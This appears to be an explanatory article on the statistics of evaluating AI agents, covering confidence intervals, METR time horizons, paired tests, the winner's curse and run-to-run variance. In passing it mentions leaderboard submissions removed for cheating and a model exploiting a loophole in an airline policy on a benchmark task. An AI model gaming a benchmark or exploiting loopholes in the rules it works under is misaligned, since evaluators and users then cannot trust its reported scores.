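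One objection is that the evaluator has to choose the prior. An evaluator who was already sure the agent was good could start with a distribution concentrated near 90% and get a narrower, higher interval from the same 28 passes. Bowyer and colleagues advise using the flat prior so that only the test results determine the interval. When they simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, contrary to the flat prior, the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true rate at least as often as the usual ones did.

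A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate, but it is usually wider than necessary. Standard software computes all three. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that calculates the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals from a table of results per query. Neither of these two intervals corrects for queries that resemble one another, and the Bayesian interval does so only if the evaluator builds the grouping into the model.

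### What a perfect score shows about reliability

Buyers of agents often care less about the average success rate than about whether failures are rare. Even if an agent passes every query in a small test, its failure rate may not be low.

Suppose an agent fails on a share q of all requests. The probability that it passes n independent queries in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 10%, the probability of 40 passes in a row would be 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, so 40 passes are good evidence against a failure rate that high. If q were 5%, the probability would be 13%, which isn't low enough to rule it out. The one-sided 95% bound is the failure rate at which a perfect score has a probability of exactly 5%:

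(1 − q)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

An agent that succeeds on 40 of 40 queries may still fail on about 7% of requests, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate. "One-sided" means that the 5% risk of error is entirely the risk that the true failure rate is above the bound. Wilson's 95% interval for the same result extends to a failure rate of 8.8%, mainly because it is two-sided and allows only 2.5% for that risk. The Bayesian method with a flat prior gives a one-sided bound of 7.0%.

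The same equation gives the number of queries needed to support a particular claim. A claim of "at most 1% failures" requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the agent has to pass 299 queries without a failure.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n after n queries without a failure, which gives 7.5% for 40 queries and 1% for 300. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small q, the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q, so the equation becomes nq ≈ 3.

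| Claim (95% confidence) | Queries needed with no failures | Queries needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| at most 10% failures | 29 | 46 |
| at most 5% failures | 59 | 93 |
| at most 1% failures | 299 | 473 |
| at most 0.1% failures | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

An agent that meets the target can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half of what the claim allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 queries without a failure. Even at 0.1%, it will fail at least one query in about a quarter of tests. A team that expects occasional failures should therefore plan a larger test that permits one or more failures, and should decide on that number before seeing any results. If the team extends a test only because the agent has just failed, the stated confidence will be too high.

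Labels also have to be very accurate. If 1% of labels reject correct work, a flawless agent would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score on 299 queries. Small benchmarks with a few faulty tasks, such as the original τ-bench, therefore can't support claims about failure rates near 1%. Even with perfect labels, an agent may pass 299 routine refunds and still mishandle an unusual one.

### METR's time horizons

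METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) described the calculation in March. The test contained about 230 tasks, from about 80 families of similar tasks, and each agent typically attempted every task eight times. METR then fitted a curve to the results:

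chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

To get a confidence interval, METR resamples the data many times and refits the curve each time. It resamples task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts, to account for the similarity between tasks in a family. The resulting intervals often ran from half the estimate to twice the estimate. METR considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical model.

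The interval was wider still for the strongest agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the longest at that point, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the width to the small number of very long tasks and to the model being close to the limit of what the test could measure. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is an extrapolation. Failures on long tasks pull down the right-hand side of the curve, and an agent that completes most long tasks leaves few failures to fit. A perfect score on 40 queries poses a similar problem, because it shows that the agent is at least fairly good but not how good.

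A handful of tasks could change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five tasks in which agents do AI research and engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspected that the drop simply reflected how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Both estimates lie within the published interval.

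Some evidence suggests that METR's intervals are realistic. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks in January, the new figures generally fell within the earlier intervals. This is only a partial check, because the enlarged set built on the old one.

The models soon became too capable for the test. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

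METR's newest release, published on November 20, 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

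Longer tasks address the main cause of the wide intervals, but they add uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Few people can spend weeks on a trial task, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In its March analysis, METR had found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The original intervals treated every human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human times, which made the intervals 14% wider. A systematic error in the human times could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally leaves the trend unchanged.

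The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR also publishes time horizons for an 80% chance of success, but not for 99%. It explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

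## How many queries does it take to tell two agents apart?

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 50 queries, and A completes 31 (62%) while B completes 26 (52%). Wilson's 95% intervals for the two scores are 48–74% and 39–65%, which overlap widely. But comparing separate intervals is needlessly crude because it ignores that both agents faced the same queries. An unusually easy set would have raised both scores without changing A's lead much. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the agents query by query.

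### Only the disagreements count

The 50 queries might divide like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 22 | 9 |
| A fails | 4 | 15 |

On 37 queries, both agents passed or both failed. These queries affect the two scores equally, so they don't help show which agent is better. The comparison depends on the other 13, of which A alone solved 9 and B alone solved 4.

The standard test for such data is McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement between equally good agents as a fair coin toss. Under this assumption, the probability that A wins at least 9 of the 13 disagreements is 1,093/8,192, or 13%. The test doubles this figure to include equally uneven splits in B's favour, which gives a p-value of about 0.27. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. To reach that threshold, A would have needed to win 11 of the 13 disagreements, a lead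 of 18 points.

The exact version of the test also sets a minimum lead for a significant difference. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) point out in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that five disagreements all favouring the same agent give p = 0.0625, and six give p = 0.031. An agent therefore needs a net lead of at least six queries, which is 12 points on a set of 50. Their data include 32 runs on 33 tasks from AssistantBench, a web-assistance benchmark. The minimum there is 18.2 points, but the best and worst runs were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair could have differed significantly.

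With more disagreements, the lead has to exceed roughly twice the square root of the number of disagreements. If two agents disagree on 100 queries, for example, one of them has to win about 20 more of those queries than the other.

A long benchmark can contain few queries that tell two agents apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. The two leaders each solved 396 of the 500 problems. Both solved 378 of the same problems and both failed on 86, so they differed on only 36, of which each solved 18.

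Deleting uninformative queries saves money on runs but does not make it easier to tell agents apart. Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 problems on which the top 20 submissions did not all get the same result. The spread of scores among the top 30 grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, which makes the leaderboard look more decisive. But McNemar's test found no significant difference between any of the 29 neighbouring pairs, either before or after the deletion.

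### From a gap to a number of queries

An evaluator who is planning a test can work out beforehand how large a gap it could detect. Let d be the share of queries on which the two agents differ, and g the true gap between their success rates. Score each query +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is g and the average of their squares is d, so their variance is d − g². Over n queries,

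standard error of the gap = √((d − g²)/n)

In the example, d is 26% and the measured gap is 10 points, so the standard error is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −4 to +24 points. If the agents had attempted separate sets of 50 queries, the standard error would have been 9.9 points.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. The usual target is 80%. The measured gap has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and 20% of the time chance will push it more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap. The true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

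n = 7.85 × (d − g²)/g²

Miller derives a sample-size formula that can be applied to one pass-or-fail run per query. If the agents differ on 20% of queries, detecting a 5-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.1975/0.0025, or about 620 queries, and a 10-point gap takes about 150. By the same formula, 50 queries can detect a gap of about 16 points, which would require the better agent to win roughly nine out of ten disagreements. This is a little optimistic, because the exact test is stricter than the formula when there are so few disagreements and would detect a 16-point gap only about 70% of the time.

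| True gap | Agents differ on 10% of queries | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 7,840 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | – | 150 | 310 |
| 15 points | – | 62 | 132 |

(The gap can't be larger than the share of queries on which the agents differ, and it equals that share only if one agent wins every disagreement. The dashes mark these cases.)

The 40% column is the baseline for judging how much pairing helps. Two agents with success rates of 75% and 70% will differ on 40% of queries if their successes are unrelated. Real agents tend to find the same queries hard, so they differ less often. If they differ on 20% of queries, the evaluator needs half as many queries to tell them apart.

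Strong agents can be even closer. Among neighbours in the top 30 of SWE-bench Verified, the median pair differed on 61 of the 500 problems, or about 12%. Differing on so few problems makes a gap of a given size easier to detect, but the median gap was only one problem. Liu and colleagues estimated that a typical pair of neighbours near the top would need around 26,000 problems of the same kind before their gap became significant. They recommend adding problems that favour one agent over another, because on most new problems of the usual kind, the leading agents would either all pass or all fail.

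How often agents disagree depends on the task. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated tests using disagreements from real results. With 48 SWE-bench tasks, the gap between two agents had to be 20.7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. With 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, it had to be 30.2 points, which implies that agents disagreed much more often on the airline tasks. The required gap was 13.3 points for 165 GAIA questions and 6.6 points for 307 programming problems from the USACO benchmark.

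These limits can matter to a buyer. On the 48 SWE-bench tasks, the highest-scoring run cost $170.78 and a rival cost $34.16. The expensive run solved seven more tasks, a lead of 14.6 points, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of pairs tested. The expensive agent might be well worth five times the price, or it might be no better, and 48 tasks are too few to tell which.

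Sample-size calculations are easy to get wrong. In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models graded on a continuous scale takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But with the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9 as he has it, which lowers the answer to about 730. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a more consequential error in widely used power calculators. A common shortcut takes the formula for two separate samples and reduces the result according to how strongly the two models' results are correlated. Kotawala shows that, for models with similar scores, this gives only half the number of queries required.

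### Picking the best of many

The comparisons so far have involved only two agents. A leaderboard may compare dozens, and a developer may try twenty versions of a prompt on the same 50 queries. Making many comparisons creates two further problems.

Comparing many agents can produce false leads. Ten equally good agents form 45 pairs, and if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two of those pairs will appear to differ. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs. With 45 pairs, p has to be below 0.0011, so an agent needs a net lead of at least 11 queries instead of 6. On a set of 50 queries, this raises the smallest significant lead from 12 percentage points to 22.

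Two other corrections are less severe. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some of the declared differences to be false but limits their expected share, usually to 5%.

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) examined the 45 pairs among the top ten on SWE-bench Verified and required a lead of at least 2 points to name a winner. When Huang judged each pair separately, 39 comparisons were too imprecise or too close to support a winner. After correcting the intervals for all 45 comparisons, Huang could not separate any pair.

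The second problem is that the winning score is too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If ten agents can each fulfil 60% of requests, and any two of them differ on 20% of queries, then on a set of 50 queries the best of the ten will score about 67% on average and the worst about 53%. The winner just happened to do best on those queries, and on a fresh set it will score 60% on average, like the others.

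Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, found the winner on that subset, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result down because chance errors are larger in a smaller set of tasks.

The estimated inflation was 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks and had 173 entries. It was 3.07 points on the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50 tasks, although only seven models competed. Under the statistical model behind these estimates, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

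The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, typically by 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose a winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the score on the first half was off by 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it. Anyone with enough queries can skip the mathematics by choosing the agent on one set and reporting its score on another.

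That only works if the evaluator knows a choice took place. A company may test many versions of a model privately and submit only the best one. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses as its reference case a report that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before a release. Variants of one model tend to succeed on the same questions, so trying 27 of them raises the threshold for significance by as much as trying 5 to 19 unrelated models would, depending on how similar the variants are.

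Outsiders rarely know how many variants of a model a provider tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before a published lead loses statistical support. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models rather than agents, one claim to third place lost its support if the provider had tried three or more variants. Of 394 claims that a model beat the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even with no hidden variants.

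### What current leaderboards can separate

On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, each agent attempts all 89 tasks at least five times. An independent reanalysis of the public results compared all 325 pairs of 26 agents. It used a task-clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's attempts together, and recalculates the gap between two agents each time. If the gap often changes sign, the tasks can't show which agent is better.

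The results could not distinguish 24 of the 25 pairs of adjacent agents in the ranking. The agents in 5th to 13th place all scored between 62% and 67%. Of all 325 pairs, 23% could not be distinguished after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so the benchmark could still tell most agents apart when they were far enough apart in the ranking.

Treating the 52,104 attempts in the leaderboard data as independent, rather than clustered by task, would have made the intervals about half as wide. Five attempts at one task show how reliably the agent does that task, but they are little evidence of how it would do on another.

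Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) reached the same conclusion about the top of the table in a newer analysis of the same benchmark, *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. They used results from 61 submissions, after removing three flagged for cheating, and found no significant difference within any of the 45 pairs in the top ten.

Dong and colleagues found the same for SWE-bench Verified, where the top ten agents were within 3.6 points of one another. Their test could detect a gap of about 6.3 points with 80% power, but the largest gap between adjacent agents in the ranking was 1.4 points. In September 2024, when the benchmark was the same size, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and the test divided them into three groups.

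They also corrected the scores using stricter tests of solutions that had originally passed, and checked whether close neighbours in the ranking changed order. Of 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, 8 swapped places. Deleting the same share of passes at random swapped about as many pairs, so the original order of these neighbours was mostly noise.

Agents are much easier to rank when their abilities vary widely and there are more queries. Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to 24 submissions to the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 problems. The submissions scored from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the researchers could distinguish 14 of the 23 pairs that were adjacent in the ranking.

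Even a very long test can fail to separate agents that rank next to each other. Chandrahas compared nine language models, not agents, on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and could not separate three of the eight pairs with adjacent ranks, whose gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. He had to use an unpaired test because results per question were not public, and a paired test might have separated more pairs.

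### A tie is not equality

A test that finds no difference between two agents doesn't show that they are equally good, because it may have had too few queries to detect even a large difference. In the 50-query example, the data are compatible with A being 24 points better than B. The Terminal-Bench reanalysis therefore overstates its result when it calls the pairs it could not separate "statistically equivalent".

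To show that two agents are practically equivalent, an evaluator has to state how large a difference would matter, then show that the interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin. Srinivasan and Menzies applied this test to their 48 SWE-bench tasks with a margin of 10 points either way. About 40% of the pairs had shown no significant difference, but only 4.8% of all pairs met the standard for equivalence.

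Showing that two agents perform about equally well takes at least as many queries as showing that they differ. If two equally good agents get different results on 20% of queries, an evaluator needs about 690 queries to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap between them is under 5 percentage points, using the customary 90% confidence interval.

Two agents can also both tie with a third and still differ significantly from each other, so a tie does not mean that two agents are equal. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, compared ten models in pairs with McNemar's test and a Bonferroni correction. The test could not separate the leader, Claude Opus 5, from six other models. Two of those six, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, differed significantly from each other.

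### When a few dozen queries are enough

In its guide, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and says that teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds. It reasons that a small sample is enough early in development, when each change to an agent tends to have a large effect. It adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder test sets.

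Suppose a developer gives an agent a tool it was missing. On 40 queries, the new version completes 14 that the old one failed and fails 2 that the old one completed. The success rate rises by 30 points (p = 0.004), and hundreds more queries would only have confirmed the improvement. A later change that fixes three queries and breaks one gives p = 0.63. The developer can then no longer tell from the score alone whether a change helped.

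Developers also learn from reading failed runs. A single transcript in which the agent books a hotel without checking the dates is enough to justify a fix, without a significance test. Reading can also reveal faults in the benchmark. Anthropic's guide describes a τ²-bench flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The benchmark labelled the run a failure and scored it the same as any other failure.

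A test set built from past failures will include some queries that were failed only by chance, and the agent will pass a few of these next time even if nobody changes anything. A fair comparison therefore reruns both the old and new versions on the same set. If the team keeps the best-scoring of many versions, that version's score will tend to be too high because of the winner's curse.

Another argument for small tests is that choosing an agent takes less evidence than proving it is better. In the earlier example, A had 9 wins and B had 4. If every possible split of future disagreements between A and B seemed equally plausible before the test, the probability that A is better is now 91%. If the two agents cost the same, a team that has to pick one today should pick A. That choice would be wrong about one time in eleven, and the mistake does little harm when the agents are close in quality.

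Srinivasan and Menzies tested successive halving, a procedure built on this kind of reasoning. The evaluator runs all the candidates on a few tasks, drops the worse half, spends more on the rest and repeats. They replayed it on the recorded results of 34 SWE-bench runs. With a quarter of a full evaluation's budget, it chose the best affordable run only about 60% of the time, but its choice scored on average 1.4 points below the best. These figures assume that the evaluator knows each task's cost in advance, which is rarely true in practice.

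### Stopping partway through a long benchmark

An evaluator with a benchmark of hundreds of queries may hope to run only some of them. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, July 2026) measures how many are needed to reach the same verdict as the full set.

Huang started from completed public results, in which all but two pairs of agents already had a winner. For each comparison, the study shuffled the tasks hundreds of times and revealed only the first part of each order. A decision rule resampled the revealed tasks and gave a verdict if at least 95% of the resamples gave the same answer; otherwise it left the comparison unresolved. The revealed tasks also had to include each group of tasks, such as each software project, in roughly the right proportion.

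A share of the tasks counted as sufficient if at most 5% of the comparisons in either direction ended in a wrong verdict, at most 5% ended in a verdict without proper coverage of the groups, and at most 25% remained unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Share needed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% | 88 |
| tau-bench | 278 | 6 | 25% | 70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 78 | 90% | about 447 |
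| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | more than 95% | more than 285 |

(SWE-bench Lite is a 300-problem selection from SWE-bench.)

The main obstacle was unresolved comparisons, not wrong verdicts. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified revealed, the rule met its targets for errors and coverage only because it left 94% of the comparisons unresolved. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks revealed.

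The share of tasks needed depends heavily on how a verdict is defined. In the table, a lead of one task is enough to win, so many near-ties have to be decided. When Huang asked whether an agent led by more than 5 points, SWE-bench Lite needed 55% of its tasks, and for 10 points it needed 35%. SWE-bench Verified stayed at 90% in both cases, which Huang links to variation among tasks and repositories and to the coverage rule. The tau-bench figure is based on only four agents. Neither 15% nor 25% can be assumed to be enough for benchmarks of that type in general.

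Running the cheapest tasks first worked poorly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set but never covered the three domains in the required proportions. When Huang forced a verdict from these tasks, the verdict was wrong in both cases where one agent led by more than 10 points on the full benchmark.

Huang states that the study does not show how agents will perform on future tasks. The 50-query example, in which A finished five queries ahead of B, shows why. If A already had that lead after 45 queries, B could at best have drawn level on the last five, so 90% of the list would have been enough to know that B would not finish ahead. Completing the list settles which agent did better on those 50 queries, but the p-value is still 0.27, and B could easily come out ahead on 50 new ones.

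## Can repeated runs or finer scoring make up for missing queries?

An evaluator with only 40 labelled queries can get more data by running the agent several times on each query or by grading each run on a finer scale than pass or fail. Both methods reduce chance error, but neither removes the uncertainty from having only 40 queries. They are more useful for comparing similar agents and for measuring how consistently an agent works.

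### Query variance and run variance

For each query, let x be the probability that the agent passes it on any one run. The agent's score then varies for two reasons. Query variance, written Var(x), measures how much x differs from query to query. Run variance comes from the agent doing different things on the same query. It is σ² = x(1 − x) for a single query, so it is largest when x is one half and zero when the agent always passes or always fails. Miller shows that with K runs on each of n queries,

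variance of the score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

where E[σ²] is the average run variance over all queries. More queries reduce both parts, while more runs reduce only the second.

In Miller's worked example, x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Var(x) is then 1/12, and E[σ²] is the average of x minus the average of x², or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With 40 queries run once, the standard error is √((1/12 + 1/6)/40), or 7.9 points. With unlimited runs of each query, the 1/6 term disappears and the standard error falls to 4.6 points, the same as for 120 queries run once.

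| Runs per query (40 queries) | Total runs | Standard error (points) | Queries run once that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7.9 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 6.5 | 60 |
| 4 | 160 | 5.6 | 80 |
| 10 | 400 | 5.0 | 100 |
| unlimited | – | 4.6 | 120 |

The first few repeats help most. But 160 runs on 160 different queries would give a standard error of 4.0 points, which is lower than any number of repeats on the original 40 can reach.

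If labels were free, a new query would therefore always be better than a second run. When a new query costs c and a run costs r, the best number of runs per query for a fixed budget is

K = √((E[σ²]/Var(x)) × (c/r))

If each GAIA question costs $50 to label and each run costs $0.85, Miller's variances imply that the best number of runs per question is about 11. If the same questions are used to test 20 agents, the labelling cost per agent falls to $2.50 per question, and the best number of runs falls to two or three. Builders of a shared benchmark should therefore spend a larger share of their budget on queries than a team testing a single agent should.

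### Why 400 runs are not 400 queries

The evaluator gets the right standard error by averaging the runs of each query, then using those averages in the calculation. Putting all 400 passes and failures into the usual formula would give 2.5 points instead of 5.0, because it would treat ten attempts at one query as attempts at ten different queries. The same mistake would have halved the intervals on Terminal-Bench.

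*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* demonstrates the error of treating repeated runs as independent, using simulated data with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The average score was about 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 63%. Pooling all 400 runs as if they were independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval of 43% to 53%. As the number of runs per task rose to 100, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, while the correct one levelled off. The framework's main result is a rule for combining uncertainty across runs, tasks and scenarios, such as retail or insurance, that includes the variance at every level.

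Real agents show the same effect. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA's validation set. Its success rate across the 1,664 runs was 44.2%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 60%. Treating the runs as independent queries would have narrowed this interval to about 42–47%. The paper's recommendations include the formula that treats runs as independent, but the wide intervals in its results are correct.

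### Run variance on a fixed list

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs. They tested three open-weight models on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperature settings. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token.) They ran each of the 12 configurations on the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts at individual problems.

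The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points. A published gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be luck.

Scores still varied at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to choose the most probable token every time. Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% in one scaffold. One reason is that rounding in arithmetic depends on details such as how a server groups requests. This can change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens, and small differences then grow. On one problem, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, after which the agent set out to search for a particular class in the first run and to check the source code in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole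 directory and solved the problem.

Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold when Bjarnason and colleagues set its temperature to 0. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, for a statistical reason. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature 0, it always gets right the questions it used to get right more than half the time, and always misses the rest. Run variance disappears, but query variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 40 questions, the standard error is then 7.9 points, however often the evaluator repeats the test.

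Every pass in these ten-run experiments used the same 500 problems, so all of the spread between passes is run variance. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the other scaffold at its usual temperature, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. For one pass at that success rate, the usual formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. Since variances add, the choice of problems must also contribute about 1.5 points, and averaging more passes would not reduce that.

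The same limit applies to the sample sizes that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend. They calculate that, at a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs nine passes for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. That many passes can show which agent is better on these 500 problems, but not whether it would also be better on new ones.

### Repeats help more in comparisons

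In a paired comparison of similar agents, much of the query variance cancels out, but the run variance does not, because each agent's results vary independently from run to run. Wang measured both variances for pairs of models across many tests and found that run variance was usually larger. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the standard error due to runs was typically more than twice that due to questions.

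Suppose two agents attempt 50 queries and get different results on 20% of them. With one run per query, the standard error of the gap between their success rates is about 6.3 percentage points. If run variance makes up four fifths of the total variance, as Wang's ratio for MATH500 implies, ten runs per query reduce the standard error to 3.3 points. Matching that with one run per query would take about 180 queries. Repeated runs help much less when estimating a single agent's success rate.

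Repeated runs can help even more when comparing two versions of the same model. In one of Wang's examples, two models trained from the same starting point were tested on SWE-bench Verified, and the standard error due to queries was only about a sixth of that due to runs. Averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised the gap between them from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Agents built on unrelated models may have different strengths, which leaves more query variance in the comparison. The relative size of the two variances also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, query variance was larger than run variance at a temperature of 0.2.

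### How much of the variance comes from the agent?

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that comes from differences between queries, Var(x)/(Var(x) + E[σ²]). It is 1/3 in Miller's example. Repeated runs cannot reduce the standard error below the square root of this correlation times the standard error with one run per query.

Mustahsan and colleagues found that this share depended heavily on the task and the model. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. Unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by 45% for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, but by only 12% for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, the share ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models.

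They also recommend reporting the intraclass correlation next to accuracy as a measure of an agent's consistency, but it can be higher even when an agent's results vary more between runs. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 had twice the intraclass correlation of GPT-4o, which they interpret as greater consistency. But their figures imply that GPT-5's run variance was also about twice as high, 0.09 compared with 0.04. GPT-4o succeeded in only 6.6% of runs, so its results could hardly vary. GPT-5 had a higher intraclass correlation because it did well on some questions and badly on others, so its query variance was eight times GPT-4o's. Reporting the run variance avoids this confusion.

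Another approach is to model the chance of success on each query. In a Rasch model, this chance depends only on the agent's ability minus the query's difficulty. The simplest version assumes that repeated runs are independent and that each has exactly this chance of success. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* instead uses a Beta-Binomial model, in which the chance for each group of repeated runs is drawn from a distribution around the predicted value, with an extra parameter for the distribution's width.

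The Beta-Binomial model fitted much better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The ranking of agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding known security flaws in software, reports a similarly large improvement in fit.

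Some of this extra variation may reflect agents' individual strengths. An agent that is weak overall may be very good at one kind of query, and a single ability score can't show that. Miller's calculation avoids the problem because it uses the observed spread of results instead of predicting each one. A Rasch model can be more useful when agents have attempted different queries, but its intervals will be too narrow if it assumes that ability and difficulty explain everything.

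### Reliability over several runs

An agent that books the right train 70% of the time may be useful if someone checks its work, but not if it works alone. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench to measure this kind of reliability. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs on the same query, averaged over the queries. For a single query that the agent gets right with probability x, it is x^k.

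Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in pass^k. Suppose one agent always passes half the queries and always fails the other half, while a second agent has a 50% chance of passing each query. Both have a success rate of 50%, but the first has a pass^8 of 50% and the second has a pass^8 of 0.4%.

To estimate pass^k, the evaluator runs each query m times, where m is at least k, and counts the successes c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

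pass^k for one query = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

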